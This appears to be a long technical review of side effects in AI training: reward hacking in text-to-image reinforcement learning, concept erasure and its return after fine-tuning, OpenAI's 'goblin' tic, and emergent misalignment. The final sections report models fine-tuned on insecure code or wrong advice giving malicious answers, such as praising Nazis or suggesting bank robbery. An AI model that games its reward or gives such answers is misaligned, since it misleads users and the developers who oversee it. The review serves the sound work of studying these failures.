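Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. If the four scores were instead 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, the advantages would not change, even though differences of 0.01 may be noise in the reward model. He et al. found that leaving out the division reduced reward hacking somewhat but was not enough by itself.

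With the KL penalty, Flow-GRPO also raised the accuracy of text written in images from 59% to 92%. To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues scored picture quality on a separate set of prompts with four automatic measures and found no appreciable decline. They concluded that very little reward hacking had occurred, although automatic measures can miss faults that people would see.

### Higher scores and worse pictures

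*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the pictures to be worse. To see how different rewards cause it, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro separately on each of these:

- HPS (Human Preference Score), which predicts the picture people would prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the requested objects
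- ORM, an AI model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Eight automatic measures were tracked over about 3,000 training steps. As with the detector, training on ORM raised its own score but lowered scores for beauty and human preference. Training on either the detector or ORM also reduced technical quality. By contrast, training on HPS raised scores for HPS and beauty, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and had more errors in their objects. Soon after 1,200 steps, the HPS-trained model's scores began to collapse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used to train any of the models, did not rise consistently under any reward.

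Training with HPS produced the saturated colours described earlier, while training with the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested object. Structural faults appeared with all four rewards, including a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models could detect such faults. They built 202 pairs of pictures, each pair generated from the same prompt, and used human judgement to label one picture faulty and the other fault-free. A reward model earned a point for scoring the fault-free picture higher and half a point for a tie.

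| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| ORM | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 |

Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, give or take 7. HPS got 108, which is no better than guessing, and Aesthetic Score got 84, so if anything it tended to score the faulty pictures higher. Grounding DINO and ORM gave tied scores on about 70% of the pairs. If a reward is the same with or without a duplicated arm, training on it does not discourage the model from drawing the extra arm.

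For their own remedy, ArtifactReward, the researchers ask an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults and use the probability of the answer "no" as the reward. They used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the question's wording automatically, without retraining the model. They don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from those pictures, so the 0.80 result may overstate how well ArtifactReward recognises new faults.

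They also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores pictures. How well a picture matches the prompt counts for 70% of its score, realism for 20% and beauty for 10%. The table gives the total scores for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

| Reward used in training | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
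| None | 0.2783 | – | 0.4685 | – |
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.3799 | 0.4514 | 0.4881 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.3821 | 0.4689 | 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.3964 | 0.4852 | 0.5121 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.4009 | 0.5161 | 0.5225 |

Every reward-trained version of the smaller model beat the version without reward training, including on realism, so the same models showed reward hacking and appeared to improve. Training the larger model on HPS, however, raised its beauty score but lowered its scores for realism and match to the prompt, and its total fell below that of the version without reward training.

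The results on realism also depend on the benchmark. On EvalAlign, another AI-scored benchmark, the smaller model's score for faithfulness to reality fell slightly after training on HPS or ORM, although realism had risen on WISE. Scores from ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully after training on any of the older rewards. That suggests the training failed to remove structural faults, but doesn't prove that the training introduced them. To find out, human judges would have to count the faults before and after training.

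### How well the remedies work

The KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but it slows learning. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with and without the penalty. They also tested their own method, GARDO, which tries to apply the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable.

| Training | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
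| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

HPSv3 is a newer human-preference score that the training did not use, and the variety score measures how much pictures of the same prompt differ. Without the penalty, the model learned to place objects correctly, but its quality and variety scores fell considerably. The ordinary penalty prevented both losses, but accuracy was 13 points lower. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with a well-chosen penalty could eventually reach the same reward as one trained without it, but took longer.

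The damage can extend to other skills. When He and colleagues trained the model only on rendering text, with the usual division by the standard deviation but no KL penalty, its text accuracy rose from 58% to 93% while its GenEval accuracy fell from 63% to 52%. A developer who tested only text rendering would have missed the regression.

GARDO compares each picture's rank on the training reward with its average rank on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If the first rank is much higher, GARDO treats the reward as doubtful. It applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the most doubtful rewards, about 10% of each batch. It also periodically replaces the frozen copy with the current model, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further learning.

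This let the model learn things it could barely do before. After training on pictures with one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects in 38% of attempts, compared with 1% for the starting model and 28% after training without a penalty. But GARDO's HPSv3 score on the GenEval task was still lower than the starting model's, so the method only partly prevented the loss of quality.

The choice of comparison scores also limits what GARDO can detect. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward had accuracies of only 0.42 and 0.68 on Hong and colleagues' faulty pictures. If both also overrate a picture with a duplicated limb, nothing triggers GARDO to penalise it. Replacing the frozen copy is also risky, because the new copy includes any damage already done. When He and colleagues extended training on text from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but GenEval accuracy fell from 65% to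 60% and the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

A developer can also train on several rewards at once. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, adding the detector to HPS gave steadier and broader gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated and had structural faults. With a reward made up of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward, He and colleagues' model took much longer to learn to write text. Combining rewards helps only if at least one of them detects the fault. ArtifactReward was useful for this reason, and it raised the WISE total in all eight comparisons in the table above. It also lowered some of the AI judge's beauty scores. The smaller HPS-trained model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because its colours were less exaggerated.

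In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported that training on a preference reward alone kept raising the reward, but actual quality soon stopped improving and then declined. They therefore added a checklist for each prompt, averaging about 18 yes-or-no questions, which an AI model used to check whether the picture contained what the user had asked for. When a prompt called for literal accuracy, another checklist penalised unwanted additions.

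They also wrote detectors for specific tricks that they had seen the generator use, such as adding garbled text that nobody requested. If a detector finds such a fault, the program cancels any positive preference reward for that picture:

new preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward, rescaled so that the average picture gets 0, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 if none does. If a detector finds garbled text in a picture, a reward of z = 1.2 drops to 0, while a reward of z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture without faults gets no bonus. Ban and colleagues chose this rule so that passing the detectors would not become another score for the generator to exploit.

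The evidence is stronger than most because people judged the result. In blind comparisons on Arena, the retrained version of the image model FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. For a stronger model, Ideogram-4, the gain was only 20 points, or about 53% of comparisons, with a margin of ±13 on the new score. However, Arena's users also supplied the votes that trained the reward model. The test shows that the method pleases those users, as intended, but people who want pictures for other uses may judge differently.

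The main results for Flow-GRPO, ArtifactReward and GARDO all depend on automatic scores, some of which come from models with known weaknesses. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, show that a single score can mislead. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture greatly alter a program's output. In one of their tests, standard training raised the HPS score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered its PickScore, another automatic score, from 20.55 to 20.21.

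Kim and Sim address this problem by training on an estimate of the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of each picture, so that a high score that depends on tiny details has little effect on training. With this change, HPS rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. They also asked 17 people to judge pictures, but say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

### Loss of variety and the "AI look"

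Training on rewards reduces variety even when the reward doesn't measure taste. In the GARDO experiments, the variety score fell from 21.84 to 15.91 when the reward measured only whether objects were correct. If several kinds of picture would satisfy the prompt but one scores slightly higher, training without a penalty keeps shifting the model towards that one.

Preference rewards can also make a model's pictures less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the automatic quality scores held up but the pictures became much less varied. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six earlier methods until each resulting model reached an Aesthetic Score of about 6, up from 5.5. Two of their three measures of variety fell under all six methods. Their own method applies the preference reward only in the middle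 of denoising, and in the last steps it rewards the model for staying close to the original model's output. It kept variety much closer to the original level, though those two measures still fell slightly.

Votes on pairs of pictures can't correct this, because each voter compares one picture from each of two models and never judges whether a hundred pictures from the same model look alike. In the earlier example of vivid and muted pictures, a model that almost always makes vivid ones will serve 40% of people badly but still win more votes than a model that matches the public's 60–40 split.

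The "AI look" usually means glossy light, strong colours, crisp detail and a good-looking person in the centre. Research has found that reward models favour most of these features. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models overemphasise bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. It shows that a picture with these features can get a high reward without meeting the specific requirements of its prompt.

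*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) argues that good-looking people in pictures distort both reward models and leaderboards. It also cites earlier work that found lower rewards for abstract art and negative expressions, and a widely used aesthetic predictor that scored pictures of women above those of men. These biases could contribute to the make-up and warm lighting that Balestrio noticed in commercial models' pictures of women, but nobody has traced those pictures to a particular reward.

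If attractive faces also sway people's votes, more votes won't remove the bias. *Position* (2025) argues against training all image models towards one idea of beauty. It says preference data reflects the tastes of particular groups and can make output more uniform. It also suggests that users may adapt their taste to what the model produces, which would make later votes a less reliable check on the model.

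Preference training is probably not the only cause of the AI look. The Qwen Team favour attractive pictures in filtering and fine-tuning, before any reward training begins. To find out how much each stage contributes, a developer would have to show people pictures from the same model before and after that stage.

Some developers now try to limit these effects during training. Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the pictures used to train their reward model, to make its scores less sensitive to them. Their generator had also drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. One of their detectors therefore compares each new picture with one the original model makes from the same prompt, and cancels the preference reward if the new one is more photographic when it shouldn't be. For prompts that leave room for invention, they switch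 off the penalty for adding details the prompt didn't mention, so that a request for a country road in an Impressionist style can still produce a road with flowers or a passer-by.

GARDO rewards variety directly. For each picture that scores above its group's average, it multiplies the advantage by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in the group, so a good picture that resembles another counts for less than an equally good one that looks different. Pictures below the average get no adjustment, so the model can't gain by making strange but poor ones. On the GenEval task, this raised the variety score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the starting model's 21.84. That score also comes from an automatic comparison of image features, so it doesn't show whether users would notice more variety in style, composition or the people shown.

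## Removing a subject from a trained image model

A developer may find only after training that a model can draw a particular actor or copy a living artist's style. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining on filtered data is expensive and often makes the pictures worse. New removal requests can also arrive at any time, for example from people using their "right to be forgotten" under European data protection law.

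Concept erasure edits a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object, style or kind of content. The edit should leave other subjects intact and survive later updates, but ordinary fine-tuning undoes many erasures.

### ESD: training the model to ignore a concept

Researchers have tested most erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, where the prompt influences the picture through parts of the network called cross-attention layers. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) explains how these layers work. Each layer multiplies every word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) by trained weights to get a key and a value. It also computes a query from each region of the unfinished picture. The layer compares the query with every word's key, and the better the match, the more of that word's value it adds to the region. With the prompt "a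 dog on a beach", the regions that are becoming the dog should mostly take in the value for "dog".

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) removes a concept by fine-tuning. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, describe its aim as making the model respond to the concept as if it had received no prompt. The program gives a partly noisy picture to a frozen copy of the original model, which estimates the noise once with the prompt "Van Gogh" and once with an empty prompt. It then calculates a target from the two estimates:

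target = e(empty) − η · [e(Van Gogh) − e(empty)]

The part in brackets is how much the prompt changes the estimate. If η is 0, the target is the estimate for an empty prompt. A positive η moves the target further from the "Van Gogh" estimate. Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. The program then trains the edited model to output this target whenever the prompt is "Van Gogh".

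Developers can choose which weights ESD changes. ESD-X changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-U changes only the other layers.

### UCE: calculating new weights

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new cross-attention weights without training. The developer picks a harmless replacement for each unwanted concept, such as "a person" for a celebrity's name, and lists other concepts to protect. UCE then looks for weights that give the celebrity's name the same keys and values as the replacement, while changing those of the protected concepts as little as possible. Because keys and values are embeddings multiplied by weights, this is a least-squares problem, which a formula can solve in one step.

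In an invented example, the two old weights are (2, 3). Each word's value is the first weight times the word's first number plus the second weight times the word's second number.

| Word | Embedding | Old value | New value, protecting "person" | New value, protecting "person" and "actor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| celebrity's name | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| actor | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

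If the developer protects only "person", the best new weights are (2, 0). The celebrity's name then has the same value as "person", but the value of "actor" falls to 0. If the developer also protects "actor", no pair of weights can meet all three targets. The least-squares solution is (1, 2), which misses each target by 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate words, but similar words still overlap.

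### How much an edit removes

Weng and colleagues tested erasure on the ten everyday categories of a standard image dataset, using simple prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the object. An object detector found the object in 96.1% of the original model's pictures. After erasure, it still found the object in 26.5% of pictures with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler, which adds small erasing modules to the network.

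Success also depends on the subject. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used UCE to remove Van Gogh's style, and a classifier still recognised it in 11% of pictures. When they used UCE to remove golf balls, the classifier still recognised them in 80%, so the edit had essentially failed. They suggest that the method's settings or the format of the text embeddings caused the failure.

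Stronger edits do more damage to similar subjects. Saha and colleagues give the example of a model that loses "tow truck" when a developer removes "garbage truck". Their method, PARSE, measures how each word in the model's vocabulary steers the denoising, and uses this to decide which words to erase and which to keep. It then adjusts the directions it erases, removing anything they share with the words it keeps. For example, it is meant to erase "apple" without affecting "fruit".

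Some methods also learn from example pictures of the unwanted subject. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that these methods can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. It adds that most benchmarks measure how strongly a method erases the subject but do little to measure whether similar subjects survive.

### What comes back after ordinary fine-tuning

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who first published their study in October 2024, asked whether an erasure survives later training that has nothing to do with it. They found that erased subjects often return, which they call concept resurgence. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, two models from 2022, and set four removal tasks:

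- **Celebrities:** they erased 100 people and used a face recognition program to count how often the right person appeared.
- **A copyrighted character:** they erased Iron Man and asked a vision-language model whether he was in the picture.
- **Objects:** they erased automobiles, ships and birds and checked the pictures with CLIP, a program that matches pictures to text.
- **Unsafe content:** they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment and used a classifier to count inappropriate pictures.

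The tests covered seven erasure methods. ESD, SDD and EraseDiff fine-tune the model. SalUn and SHS first find the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept, then fine-tune those. UCE calculates new weights, and MACE combines that kind of calculation with fine-tuning.

After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on other pictures of the same general kind. For the celebrity task, these were 250 pictures of ten people who were not on the erased list. For the object task, they were pictures of eight other things, including trout, roses and lobsters. The table shows the share of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 that contained the unwanted content before and after this fine-tuning.

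| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
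| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

After ESD, the erased celebrities still appeared in about one picture in seven, and fine-tuning raised that share to 95%. With MACE, the share rose from 4% to 39%. With UCE it barely changed, even though UCE faced a harder test. Most of the models received LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA brought nothing back after UCE, so the researchers retrained all of the UCE model's weights instead.

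The celebrity results don't prove that unrelated pictures bring a subject back, because the new training also used named portraits of famous people. The object results are more convincing. Birds, ships and cars have little in common with roses and lobsters, yet EraseDiff went from almost never generating the erased objects to generating them nearly every time. The Iron Man results deserve less weight because they come from only five prompts.

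Stable Diffusion 2.1 also gave similar results with the three methods reported. For celebrities, the score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 with ESD, from 0.804 to 0.934 with SDD, and from 0.002 to 0.004 with UCE. For unsafe content, the score rose from 0.155 to 0.780 with ESD. Iron Man did not return after being removed with ESD.

How fully a method removes a subject is separate from how well the result holds up when the model is later changed. UCE's score for unsafe content hardly moved after fine-tuning, but it was already 0.649 before. The researchers had chosen prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, so UCE had probably removed little that could come back. EraseDiff removed celebrities completely, with a score of 0.000, but after fine-tuning they returned in 69% of pictures. A developer who measured only the change after fine-tuning would wrongly prefer UCE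 for unsafe content, and one who measured only removal would wrongly prefer EraseDiff for celebrities.

Very little further training can bring back an erased subject. After the erasure method MACE had removed ten celebrities from a model, they began to reappear within 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 pictures. With ESD, another erasure method, subjects came back much more strongly when more of them had been erased at once. The other six methods did not show this pattern.

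People who download an erased model and fine-tune it on their own pictures may not know that this could restore content the original developer had removed, even if they don't ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the developer or the person who fine-tuned the model should then be responsible.

### Why erased subjects return

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that an erased subject returns because fine-tuning partly moves the model back along the directions that drawing the subject depends on. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and we can picture the overall change as an arrow. Unless the arrow is at exactly a right angle to those directions, part of the change runs along them. An arrow at 80 degrees to a direction still extends 17% of its length along it.

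They worked this out mathematically for a much simpler model, in which a single matrix estimates the noise and the erasure was perfect. Their first result concerns the gradient, which tells training how to change the weights:

gradient in the erased directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ

Here γ measures the overlap, from 0 to 1, and α is close to 0 for a very noisy picture and close to 1 for a nearly clean one. Their second result gives the size of the change in the weights:

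change in the erased directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ / (α · λ + 1 − α)

λ is the most that the new training pictures vary along any erased direction. Take α = 0.5 and a small overlap of γ = 0.01. The gradient is then at least 0.14. If λ is 1, the weights change by at least 0.14 as well, but if λ is 0.1, they change by at least 0.26. If the new pictures hardly vary in the erased directions, there is less in the data to hold the weights in place, and a weak push moves them further.

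The researchers conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but their formula doesn't quite support this. It defines γ by the direction of the new training that overlaps least with the erased subject, so if even one direction doesn't overlap at all, γ is 0 and the formula doesn't guarantee any resurgence. They also say it is still unknown whether the result applies to nonlinear models, which include all real image generators. The overlap explanation is plausible, but developers can't yet use it to predict how much of a subject will return after a given update.

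It also doesn't fully explain why UCE is so stable. The researchers suspect this is partly because UCE ties a celebrity's name directly to a general idea such as "a person" and changes only the cross-attention layers. Changing only those layers can't be enough by itself, because their main ESD experiments also edited cross-attention layers and the celebrities came back.

### Erased objects in answer to other prompts

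An erased object sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else. In one example, the researchers used MACE to erase five kinds of object, including automobiles, then fine-tuned the model on other pictures. When they asked for an airplane, which they had not erased, the model drew an automobile.

Fine-tuned models rarely drew an erased object for an unrelated prompt. The researchers counted the cases, over 2,000 prompts, in which a model did so after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 pictures, for SDD with five erased objects, but it varied so much between runs that the true rate could be much lower. MACE reached 0.4%, UCE 0.37% and ESD 0.02%, while EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had no cases.

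Even a low rate could matter if the erased content is seriously harmful and the model has many users. A filter that checks only the prompt would let through a harmless request for an airplane, so the developer would also need to check the finished picture. But the experiment covered only objects, and nobody has shown that erased people or unsafe content appear in this way.

### Making an erasure last

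Later work confirms that resurgence is a wider problem. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that leading methods for removing unsafe content largely lost their effect after fine-tuning on harmless data, and that in some cases the model became almost as harmful as before the erasure. They propose a training method, ResAlign, that is meant to keep the content out. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, also found that safeguards often failed after harmless fine-tuning, and they built a benchmark to test for this because few evaluations do.

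Aladawi and colleagues tried to harden a model after erasure by training it for 100 more steps. Before this training, they ran the model on subjects that look like the erased one and recorded which directions its internal signals used. During training, they removed the part of each update that lay along those directions.

To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 500 pictures in ten stages, starting with subjects close in meaning to the erased one and moving further away. They used pictures from a different model so that the training data wouldn't carry over what Stable Diffusion 1.4 had learned. A subject counted as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and a second measure agreed. The table compares ESD-U alone with two defences. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier method, simulates later fine-tuning while it erases.

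| Erased subject | ESD-U alone | With hardening | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Back at checkpoint 6, peak 71.4% | Not back, peak 28.6% | Back at checkpoint 7, peak 35.2% |
| Golf ball | Back at checkpoint 1, peak 75.0% | Back at checkpoint 4, peak 40.0% | Not back, peak 22.5% |

Neither defence worked for both subjects. Hardening counts as a full success for Van Gogh only because the style appeared in 28.6% of the pictures at the worst point, just below the 30% limit. The golf ball's early return after ESD-U alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning began with the pictures most similar to golf balls.

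Aladawi and colleagues' golf ball results contradict their claim that hardening guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. Hardening restricts only its own 100 training steps, so whoever fine-tunes the model afterwards can still change the weights in any direction. It also made no difference for golf balls that ESD-X had erased, which returned at checkpoint 4 with or without it. Hardening takes only about six minutes, though, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning.

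One of their comparisons supports the idea that overlap matters. When they hardened the model using things that look like a golf ball, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, the golf ball returned at checkpoint 4. With other sports balls, such as tennis balls and basketballs, it returned at checkpoint 2. The overlap seems to depend more on appearance than on category. If so, a developer can't judge from captions alone whether new training pictures are likely to bring back an erased subject.

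Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualErase* that most methods only change what the words in a prompt lead to, so the model can still draw the subject. They make pairs of pictures, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style and a realistic version of the same scene. They add noise to the first picture and train the model to remove it in a way that leads to the second, both with the prompt and without one. An extra training term keeps the model's behaviour on the realistic pictures close to that of the original model.

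A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 76% of the pictures the original model made from ordinary prompts. The share fell to 0% after VisualErase, 2% after ESD and 4% after MACE. Standard measures of general quality changed little. Xiang and colleagues designed their durability tests around deliberate attempts to recover erased content, so the tests don't show whether the erasure would survive a routine update.

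### Checking what remains inside the model

A model may stop drawing a subject without having lost the ability. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by auditing six erasure methods on 13 subjects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked for internal signals linked to the subject that were weaker in the edited model than in the original. They then added the original pattern back to the edited model's signals, without changing the prompt or the weights, and checked whether the subject reappeared. As a control, they added random patterns of the same kind.

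In about a fifth of the prompt and noise combinations tested, the edit plainly failed, and the model still drew the subject without any help. In 40 of the 67 combinations of method and subject that could be audited, the subject returned clearly more often with the original pattern than with a random one.

After removal, objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted subjects returned in only 14 of 39. These counts are probably too high, because the researchers ran each audit in two ways and counted the better result, and because they used some of the test results to choose their settings.

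They therefore ran a new test with fixed settings on a model from which UCE had erased cats. A detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures with the original pattern and in none with a random one. This result was below their threshold for success. In a separate sample, human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. This is reasonable evidence that the edited model can still draw cats to some extent. But the added pattern comes from the original model, so it may supply part of what the edited model had lost. Shi and colleagues say the amount of information left after erasure is still unresolved.

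This kind of audit can't replace a fine-tuning test. In the main audit, cats, bicycles, trucks and fire hydrants returned in most pictures after UCE had erased them. Yet UCE was also the method whose erased celebrities and objects hardly returned after fine-tuning. The two studies erased different subjects, but the contrast suggests that a model can keep much of its ability to draw a subject even when ordinary training doesn't bring it out. An audit also requires the weights of both the original and the edited model, which users of a closed product don't have.

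Almost none of this evidence comes from current models. The tests of harmless fine-tuning by Suriyakumar and colleagues and by Aladawi and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion models from 2022, as did the main experiments on VisualErase and in the audit. Shi and colleagues also ran a pilot on one newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, with one subject and one erasure method. The subject, a breed of dog, reached the detector's threshold in 11 of 48 pictures with the original pattern and 8 of 48 with a random one, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilot did not test later fine-tuning. UCE's good results on celebrities may also not carry over to newer generators, because a model that processes words and image together in one network may not have the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits.

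## Predicting what else a training change will alter

Erased subjects can return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. More generally, many behaviours can fit the same training examples or rewards, and the developer doesn't choose which of them the model will carry over to other requests.

The best-documented cases come from text models. In one simple case, Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced this fault to about 250 training examples that correct false claims about inventions. One example asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target answer is that he didn't. The examples teach the model to reject false premises, but they also fit the cruder rule of rejecting every claim worded this way. The fault became rarer when the researchers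 trained with fewer of these examples or added some that confirmed true claims.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

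The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

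The system prompt's instruction to use playful language explains some of this. To find out what else was involved, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words. OpenAI wanted playfulness and had not intended to favour creature metaphors.

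OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it, though from a much lower level without it. This can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. During reward training, the model writes sample answers, and OpenAI uses some of these as examples in later fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, so do the new examples, and the next model mentions goblins more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

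OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. The tendency was already in its weights, so withdrawing a system prompt could not remove it.

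OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex a standing instruction against creature words. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, allows a creature only if it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This hides the model's habit of mentioning creatures but doesn't remove it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

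OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, but the company does not describe training the same model without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from that reward.

### Narrow training that causes wide misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much more serious side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes but didn't warn about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Examples in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) include praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

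The original experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model malicious. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but that secretly writing it for someone who wants working software is more consistent with a malicious assistant.

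In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

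Later replications found high rates of misaligned answers in other models and subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. The tests differ, so these rates don't show which subjects are more dangerous to train on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the damage was uneven across questions, so a single rate hides a lot of variation.

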